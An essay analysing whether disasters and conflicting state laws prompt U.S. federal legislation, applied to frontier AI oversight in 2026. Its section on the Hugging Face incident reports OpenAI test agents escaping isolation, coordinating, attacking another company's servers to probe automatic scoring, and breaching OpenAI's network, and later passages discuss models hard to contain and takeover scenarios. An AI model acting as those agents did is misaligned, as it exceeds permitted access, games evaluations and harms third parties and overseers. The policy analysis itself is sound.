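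To measure how often disasters lead to laws, researchers would have to list every disaster of a given type and then check what followed. This is difficult because they would have to decide what counts as a disaster, how long to wait for a law, and whether the law would have passed anyway. Birkland's comparison of four types of event comes closer to this because it includes disasters that failed to change policy. A later encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, concludes that focusing events work differently in different periods and policy fields. A single success rate for all disasters would therefore not mean much.

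In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to test whether news coverage itself affects the government's response. Worse disasters get more coverage, so they compared disasters that happened during other big news events, such as the Olympic Games, with those that happened at quieter times. The United States was less likely to send relief when other news displaced coverage of a disaster. The Olympics don't affect how much help victims need, so this is good evidence that attention itself influences the government's response.

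But sending relief is much easier than passing a law. The administration can do it without 60 senators, and no industry loses money. Research on state gun laws suggests that a mass shooting can lead lawmakers to introduce more bills without those bills becoming law or making the rules stricter. The evidence suggests that a disaster reliably leads to hearings and bills, and sometimes to a law if one was already close to passing.

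Even when Congress did pass a law after a disaster, it is uncertain how much the disaster contributed. The drug act of 1938 and the aviation act of 1958 would probably have passed within a few years without one. The 1962 drug amendments are stronger evidence that a disaster mattered, because Kefauver's bill was losing support and the president changed his position after the thalidomide story broke. Sarbanes-Oxley is similar, because the bill's prospects were uncertain before WorldCom's disclosure and no senator voted against it afterward.

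### Are laws passed in haste badly made?

Critics of crisis legislation argue that frightened lawmakers choose whatever remedy is available, and that the results are hard to undo. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug-testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "knee-jerk legislation". In its account, Congress and the FDA made animal tests the standard way to show that a drug is safe, although such tests might not have prevented the thalidomide disaster that led to the 1962 rules. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals.

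Opponents of the 1962 amendments said that the law discouraged research, raised prices and denied patients a choice that should have been theirs. FDA approvals of new single drugs fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known version of this argument about finance in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed the research on several of the act's main requirements, such as fully independent audit committees and limits on auditors' consulting work, and found little evidence that they would prevent fraud. In her view, Congress adopted proposals that advocates had promoted for years, without asking whether they would have stopped Enron. Under Kingdon's mechanism,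 only proposals that already exist can pass during a crisis, so Congress may pass one that has little to do with the problem.

These laws were arguably less hasty than they look. Congress had worked on the drug bill for more than four years when the elixir deaths occurred, Kefauver had held hearings since 1959, and Curtis's engineers had studied air traffic for over a year. Only the last stage was quick. The drug bill's more damaging rush came in 1933, when there was no disaster. Cavers recalled that the drafters hurried to introduce the bill before a special session ended and did not show the industries a text. Copeland later admitted that he had not read all of it. The suspicion this caused never went away, and Cavers thought the bill would have progressed faster if the drafters had taken more time at the start.

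The clause that Congress added most quickly, the 1938 requirement that drugs undergo a safety review before sale, has held up well. Congress added it in direct response to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Twenty-three years later, it gave Frances Kelsey of the FDA the legal basis to keep thalidomide off the American market when she refused to accept weak clinical evidence. Critics of animal testing may be right about the method, but the power to demand proof of safety prevented a great deal of harm.

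The fall in drug approvals is harder to interpret. Congress wanted the 1962 law to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so some decline was intended. The two averages do not show how many of the missing drugs would have worked, or how many companies would have developed fewer drugs anyway. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence did not establish whether the act was the cause or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

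Congress can correct some mistakes later. Small companies complained for years about the cost of the outside audits of internal controls that Sarbanes-Oxley required, and Dodd-Frank permanently exempted the smallest ones in 2010, eight years and another crisis later. Romano has therefore proposed that crisis laws expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews them. An expiry date would be attractive for frontier AI because the technology may change completely within a few years, but it would also give opponents a second chance to let the law lapse once the public had stopped paying attention.

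## Did the AI incidents of 2026 move Congress?

Between July and early December 2026, members of Congress reacted to AI incidents with letters, an investigation, a hearing and several new bills, but neither chamber voted on a frontier AI oversight law. In the older cases, a disaster helped most when a bill was already close to passing. The events of 2026 test that pattern directly, though over a short period.

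### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly and were looking for another way to pass. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Some noted that the attack went beyond their assignment but joined in anyway.

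OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, and called it a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so a law that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

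METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July, which left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR said any removal important to the conclusions was noted.

Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents were responsible, and the two detailed reports came out on August 26. Congress did little at first. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission, but it grew out of their June draft. In August, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the heads of AI companies to testify (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

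Sen. Josh Hawley opened an investigation only in September, seven weeks after the admission. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless for the company to keep testing after detecting the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press story, suggests that lawmakers were also reacting to a resignation at Anthropic that week.

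### The September warnings

The researchers who spoke out in September warned of human extinction. The executives who followed them mostly called for slower development.

- **Jacob Coxon**, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on September 8 that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030.
- **Evan Hubinger**, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.
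- **Samuel Marks**, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.
- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months.
- **Elon Musk** of SpaceXAI and **Sam Altman** of OpenAI endorsed Amodei's position within hours. **Demis Hassabis** of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but that the details needed work.

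The researchers' statements come from Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) and Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). The executives' statements come from Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

The executives agreed on pace but not on legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks on a safety bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Some people also doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture",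 meaning an attempt to get rules that favor them over competitors.

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Solender said lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Some Democrats were unconvinced. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

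On September 16, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson pointed to a 273-page report that a bipartisan task force had issued in December 2024 and said, "we're right there where we need to be." Moments later he said that nobody yet knew what a law should look like, because Congress lacked the latest information from the labs. *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability* (Shutt, 2026) reports that the House left that day for a seven-week break. In the Senate, John Kennedy tried and failed the same day to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent.

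Hawley held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack on September 30 in the homeland security subcommittee he chairs. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots," and said that next time "we may not be so lucky." Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents.

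The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents run loose (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Separate Commerce Committee talks on a safety bill had stalled the day before.

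### October and November

On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK had heard of successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

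The House was still away, so it could not have passed a bill in response. The episode was also an awkward argument for regulating AI developers, because their models had helped find the flaws. It was a better argument for repairing widely used software faster.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Three days later, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The suit is very unlikely to have prompted the outline, because three days is too little time to negotiate one.

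On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

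In the ten days after the Axios report, Jacobs and her colleagues released their full draft, and Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Sen. Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. The report may have added some urgency, but the SAFE outline was already public.

### Why was there no statute by December?

The lack of visible victims is part of the explanation. The July attack mainly harmed another technology company, and the September warnings were about something that had not happened. Liu quotes five witnesses at Hawley's hearing: a law professor, three people from AI research groups and an executive from an industrial security firm. None represented Hugging Face. By contrast, teenage victims campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, as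 saying, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

But Congress has acted on a near miss before, when it passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide. In that case a bill was already before the Senate, and President Kennedy asked for a stronger one.

Disputes over blame explain less of Congress's response. OpenAI had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the open question was whether the company had broken the law. Before California sued OpenAI, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued the company under the state's computer-access law, asking for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit".

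Paul Ohm, the law professor at the hearing, said that existing laws might apply but that courts would produce confusing results for some time. Criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain serious harms even without proof of carelessness. Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." The legal uncertainty gave lawmakers a reason to legislate, although the lawsuits were also a reason to wait for the courts.

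The election calendar left Congress less time to act. The House spent less than two weeks in session in August and September, and its leaders sent members home a day early. But it was due back for two weeks in November and three in December, and by December 5 it had used some of that time without voting on an AI safety bill. The calendar also gave Democrats who expected to win a majority less reason to accept a weak compromise in September. Rep. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress".

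President Trump's dismissal of the risk was probably more important. On September 10 he said that he had no concerns about human extinction from AI, and within days he was calling the issue a "hoax". Hawley continued his investigation anyway, and Sen. Thom Tillis, who was about to retire, objected to the word "hoax", according to Roll Call. But Trump's position meant that Republican leaders could leave safety bills off the schedule without embarrassing him, and Johnson did so. The warnings also did not settle the Senate dispute over who should test the models. Talks continued for more than two weeks after the executives' statements, but then stopped.

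It may have been too early to expect a law. By December 5, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's admission. Congress took about eight months to act after the first elixir deaths and after Enron's bankruptcy, and a similar delay would put a law in late March 2027.

The new bills offer some evidence that the incidents had a delayed effect. The SAFE AI Act's provisions on internal testing and on liability for unintended actions closely fit the Hugging Face attack, and in announcing the bill, Jacobs cited models that had hacked other companies. The election is a competing explanation, since sponsors who expect a Democratic majority in January can ask for more oversight.

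The incidents had less visible effect on Republican support. Three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, but only one had signed on to any of the three comprehensive bills that members published in November and December. These bills also dropped preemption, so the comparison does not show that Republicans had become less worried about AI. It does suggest that alarm alone had not persuaded many of them to support stronger rules.

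### What kind of incident would be enough?

Observers more often describe the incidents they fear than say which one would change a senator's vote. One of the more direct predictions is secondhand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in late 2025 that the head of a leading AI company expected governments to regulate only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell did not name the executive, so the claim is hard to check.

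The FRONTIER Act sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account suggests that the July attack came anywhere near that. An incident on that scale would have obvious victims, which the July attack lacked, but Congress's response would still depend partly on the kind of incident.

**Mass-casualty misuse**, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to design, would produce the most victims. But developers could argue that the person who carried out the attack was to blame, and Congress might respond with a narrow rule on weapons-related information. Ohm's proposal for strict liability covers only cases in which an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so a court might still have to decide how far a model that only gave advice had caused the deaths.

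**A loss of infrastructure** would affect many voters at once. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told Hawley's subcommittee about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempts failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette said many small American utilities don't have enough staff or money to monitor their networks. But he recommended better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact during attacks, and Congress could adopt both after a blackout without placing any duty on AI developers.

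A model that escapes its developer's control would make the most direct case for a frontier AI oversight law, because the developer would be the obvious party to regulate. Amodei's warning about the internet describes an extreme version. The July attack was a mild version and did not produce a statute within months, so a second attack of the same size probably would not either. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, the next such incident could do irreversible damage before Congress had time to respond.

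A smaller incident might be enough if it changed the president's mind or led the companies to endorse a particular bill. Congress passed the 1962 drug law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon after scandals weakened resistance to bills that already existed. Even a disaster that killed many people could lead only to hearings if the president and the House speaker kept the positions they held in September and the dispute over testing remained unresolved.

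### Secrecy or emergency powers instead of a law

An incident could also make a statute less likely by pushing companies to disclose less. METR said its investigators knew while editing their report that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily, and within three months it faced two lawsuits and a Senate investigation. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should say as little as possible. Without a duty to report, Congress might not hear about the next attack unless the victim noticed it.

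Axios found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Not releasing them would protect the public from their misuse, but outsiders would know less about what they could do. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July attack supports this, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of it.

The president could also respond to a disaster alone. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. An emergency order can take effect within hours, whereas a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. After the September warnings, the White House negotiated a voluntary agreement with six companies, and it could go much further after a disaster. Members of Congress glad to avoid a difficult vote might then treat the problem as solved, much as Congress left most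 of the response to Three Mile Island to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Hawley draws the opposite conclusion from the executive's informal action. He told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was already testing some models, but he wanted a law to "put a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue. On that view, emergency measures could become the basis for a statute if enough members of Congress were wary of leaving them to the president.

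## Do conflicting state laws bring a federal one?

Companies that oppose federal regulation sometimes start asking for it once several states have passed laws. Congress can then act without a disaster to prompt it, because the industry that used to block the bill is lobbying for it. This is how Congress came to pass statutes on car exhaust, junk email and food labels. More than 20 years of state laws on data breaches and consumer privacy have not had the same result. By mid-2026 three states had frontier AI safety laws, but it is unclear whether these will lead to a federal one.

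### Why companies change their minds

In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that part of the pressure for the first important federal air pollution laws came from the car and soft coal industries, which faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws and wanted one federal standard to displace them. They doubted that Congress's good intentions fully explained the federal laws.

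DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, built on this argument and named it "defensive preemption". A company that sells nationwide would usually prefer no rules at all, so it first opposes them everywhere. If a few states legislate anyway, it has to pay to comply with each state's law and expect more to follow. At some point a moderate federal law that overrides the states costs less than the state laws it would replace, so the company prefers it, even though it would still rather have no rules.

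Supporters of regulation may turn to Congress because they fear that states will weaken their rules to attract industry, or that pollution will drift in from a state that does nothing. Even without these fears, they may be unsatisfied with laws in only a handful of states. DeShazo and Freeman call the moment when both companies and supporters of regulation want a federal law the "regulatory sweet spot". But companies want that law to limit how strict state rules can be, while supporters of regulation want it to set a minimum that states can exceed.

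The article's own example counts against its theory. DeShazo and Freeman thought that state climate laws had brought industry and environmentalists together, and they expected a federal law with tradable emission permits soon. The House narrowly passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains the failure by the interests of states rather than industries. In his account, Congress federalized air pollution law in 1970 because heavily developed states were already cleaning up and gained from imposing minimum standards on less developed competitors. He argues that a climate law would have made most states worse off in the short and medium term, because they burned coal or gas for electricity.

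The obstacle Johnston describes is smaller for AI, because the costs of a frontier safety law would fall on a few companies, most of them in California, and few members of Congress have a frontier developer in their district. But his objection to the theory still applies. State laws can explain why an industry asks Congress for help, but not why a majority would agree.

### Four laws that followed state action

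**Car emissions.** California adopted the first vehicle emission standards under a 1959 state law. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, the car industry publicly argued that exhaust was an urban problem that did not justify costly national controls, but in retrospect it preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state ones. James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators in 1965 that "you would go out of your mind" designing engines for a different standard in each state. Congress authorized federal standards that year but did not override state ones.

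By 1967 several states were preparing to copy California's vehicle emission standards, and car manufacturers asked for a single national standard. Congress barred states from setting their own, but California's delegation persuaded it to make an exception for states that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. A federal appeals court later said that the manufacturers had feared 51 standards, sought one and got two. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* describes how Congress kept the number at two. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly, and in 1990 it prohibited any state action that would force companies to build a "third vehicle".

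The exception gave the strictest state a reason to accept preemption, and it kept working for decades. California needs a federal waiver for its standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted at least 71 between 1968 and 2017, according to *State Authority to Regulate Mobile Source Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Dotson, 2019). But the exception was never fully secure. The first Trump administration revoked a waiver in 2019, and Congress cancelled three more in 2025.

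**Junk email.** In 2003 California passed a law banning marketing email to or from a California address unless the recipient had consented or already did business with the sender. Individuals could sue, and the penalties were heavy (FindLaw, *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*). The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, and marketers "aggressively lobbied Congress" to override at least the most disruptive parts before then (Archie 2003, *Spam Gets Canned*). President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003.

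The federal CAN-SPAM Act let companies send unsolicited email until the recipient opted out. It displaced anti-spam statutes in 36 states, by the count in Davis Wright Tremaine's *President Bush Signs CAN-SPAM Act Into Law* (2003), although states could still punish false or deceptive messages. The act had so much industry support because it preempted state laws, according to FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*.

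**Genetically modified food.** Vermont, a state of about 625,000 people, required plain labels on genetically modified food from July 1, 2016. Earlier efforts to pass a federal law had failed, and Downey Brand's *GMO Labeling* credits the approaching Vermont date with getting Congress to act. The Senate passed a bill 63 to 30 in early July, and the House passed it 306 to 117 a week later, hours before a seven-week recess (Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016)). President Obama signed it on July 29.

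Food companies had wanted a purely voluntary federal system, but they accepted a mandatory one that was less strict than Vermont's. Companies could use an electronic code instead of words, and shoppers would need a smartphone and a signal to read it, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016). States could no longer require any disclosure that was not identical to the federal one.

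**Industrial chemicals.** Congress had hardly changed the main federal chemicals law since 1976, and critics thought it made restricting a dangerous substance nearly impossible. States began banning individual chemicals, such as certain flame retardants. The chemical industry's main trade group, which had resisted reform, then supported a stronger federal program in exchange for limits on the states. The House passed the bill 403 to 12, and Obama signed it in June 2016. The law requires EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and judge their risks without regard to cost. States generally may not impose new restrictions on a chemical while EPA is studying it as a high priority, or contradict EPA's final decision, but restrictions from before April 22, 2016 stayed in force.

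The chemicals law is the most encouraging of the four for people who want AI oversight, because it gave the federal regulator real new powers. On spam and food labels, Congress mostly gave companies relief from stricter state laws.

### Why breach notices and privacy went nowhere

California's law requiring companies to tell people when hackers have taken their data took effect in 2003. Other states copied it, and by 2018 all 50 had one. Because the laws' deadlines and definitions differed, many companies asked Congress for a federal standard. But a company that suffers a breach can look up each customer's state and send the required letter, which is tedious but manageable with lawyers' help. Banks and retailers also disagreed about who should pay for breaches and what security rules retailers should follow, so they did not push for the same bill.

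Congress came closer on consumer privacy. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and about 20 states had comprehensive laws by 2025. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee by 53 to 2 in July 2022. It would have overridden most state privacy laws while giving consumers a limited right to sue. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never brought the bill to the floor. Sen. Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

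In April 2024 Cantwell and Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican who chaired the House committee, announced a compromise called the American Privacy Rights Act. Business groups objected to giving individuals the right to sue, and House Republican leaders opposed the bill. A later draft dropped civil rights protections to win over Republicans, but it lost the support of civil rights groups as a result. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup in June, minutes before it was due to start.

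State privacy laws may even have reduced the demand for a federal one. Most of them followed a model from Virginia that companies found fairly easy to accept and that did not let individuals sue. A company that had already paid to comply with California's law, and faced mild rules elsewhere, would have gained little from a federal statute that exposed it to new lawsuits.

### What made the difference?

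In the cases where a federal law followed, companies could not easily adapt the product to each state. A carmaker does not want to build several engines for one model, a food company cannot control which box ends up in Vermont, and an email address does not show where its owner lives. By contrast, companies can easily vary a data breach letter by state. Chemicals are in between, since a manufacturer can reformulate a product but would rather not do so for one state.

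Timing also helped the spam and food laws pass. Congress passed the first just before California's rules took effect and the second just after Vermont's did. Once a strict state law has been in force for a few years, companies have already paid to comply, so overriding it saves them less. Privacy bills reached Congress after companies had paid their biggest compliance costs.

The strict state's power in Congress mattered less consistently. California won an exemption for its car standards and had a Speaker who could stop the 2022 privacy bill, but its delegation didn't save its spam law. Vermont, with three members of Congress, could be outvoted. Exemptions and protection for older state laws were useful concessions in two of the four cases, and Congress passed the other two laws without them.

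The number of state laws seems to be a poor guide to whether Congress will act, though with so few cases the evidence is only suggestive. Congress passed a federal law in 2016 in response to one small state's law, but it has not passed one in response to 50 state data breach laws.

### Do the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois conflict?

California's SB 53, which Gov. Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the three frontier safety laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a frontier model, more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three require those large developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to issue a transparency report before they release a new model. The main differences, set out in Latham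 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
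| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

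These laws overlap much more than they conflict. No provision in the table forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, registers in two states and hires an auditor satisfies all three laws. Latham & Watkins told clients that, apart from the audit, existing compliance programs should meet Illinois's rules with "only modest adjustments". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created what was essentially a national framework.

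The states seem to have aligned their laws on purpose. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. This alignment makes compliance easier for developers, but it also weakens the pressure on Congress to act. Because a company can publish one framework and send the same incident report to several agencies, the three laws look more like the earlier breach-notice laws than the rules for car engines.

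The exception is Illinois's audit, which covers a developer's compliance with the whole act and must include a report assessing the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify to do the audit at first, since ordinary auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers seldom have audit experience. If a fourth state required a different audit by a different kind of auditor, the duplication would become expensive. Even then, the audits would all cover the same company and models, so states could also agree to accept each other's.

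Companies that complain of a patchwork often mean state laws on subjects such as discrimination by automated systems, companion chatbots and AI in health care. These laws vary more than state frontier safety laws do, and a federal law that displaced only frontier safety rules would leave them all in place.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on attaching preemption to the defense bill. In the order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked two independent agencies to look for ways to override state rules, and he directed White House advisers to draft a bill that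 would do so. The draft was supposed to leave in place state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state governments' own use of AI.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and the second argument is hard to make when Congress has not passed an AI law. The main legal dispute has been over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which the order criticized. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, treats that dispute as the test case.

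The order did not stop states from passing frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Gov. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Pritzker said at the time that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", but that they had been unwilling. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes his signature as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

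The White House also kept seeking preemption through Congress, publishing its legislative recommendations in March 2026. But its talks on trading preemption for child safety bills had produced no agreement or bill text by June 12, the day a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI (Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026)). The subpoena showed that states can investigate AI companies as well as pass laws about them, and companies would want to know whether a federal deal limited both.

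### What the companies asked of Congress

In 2025 most large developers wanted relief from state laws and offered little in return. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily worked with federal testers. Google, in its own proposals, called for preempting state laws on frontier models. Meta complained of a growing patchwork of inconsistent rules and put money into state elections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups backed the ten-year moratorium that the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove.

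Anthropic was the exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that the moratorium was too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard, which could then supersede state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI's position had changed considerably by September 2026, when it backed Senate talks on a bill that would preempt state laws and create new federal duties. Stan notes that Sen. Ted Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. The duties may therefore have been narrow, but supporting them still went well beyond offering voluntary cooperation. Anthropic was warier of the Senate version. Google's position was less clear, because Demis Hassabis's support for slower development did not commit the company to any bill.

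Trade groups seem to have moved less. They opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act even though it offered three years of preemption. One likely reason is its stricter audit requirement. The draft would have required outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires them once a year, and California and New York don't require them. Another likely reason is that most members of these groups use AI models rather than build them, so they worry more about rules on how businesses use AI, which the draft left to the states.

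The companies with the largest remaining complaints about state law would gain little from frontier preemption. The developers it would help most had already complied with SB 53 for almost a year by December 2026. This is an important difference from 2003, when the email marketers who faced California's law were the same companies that would benefit from the federal one.

### When does a deal exist?

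A developer should accept a federal law if it costs less than the state laws it replaces, including those the developer expects to come. Safety advocates should accept preemption only if the federal law protects the public better than the state laws they would lose. An example with invented numbers shows when both conditions can hold.

Suppose a developer gains one point of safety for every $1 million a year it spends on precautions, and nothing from spending on duplicate paperwork. In this example, existing state laws cost the developer $30 million a year, with $20 million for precautions and $10 million for duplication. There is also a 40 percent chance of new state laws that would cost another $50 million a year, with $30 million for precautions and $20 million for duplication.

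1. The developer expects to pay $30 million plus 40 percent of $50 million, or $50 million in all.
2. The advocates expect 20 points plus 40 percent of 30, or 32 points.
3. A single federal rule involves no duplication, so a rule that costs $40 million buys 40 points. Both sides prefer it to the state laws.

Any federal ceiling that costs between $32 million and $50 million would be acceptable to both sides. The $18 million gap is the expected duplication, so a deal would turn wasted effort into safety or savings. If the states harmonized their laws and cut the expected duplication to $4 million, the range would shrink to $32 million to $36 million. A deal would still be possible, but neither side would gain enough to fight hard for it. The California, New York and Illinois laws leave Congress in roughly this position.

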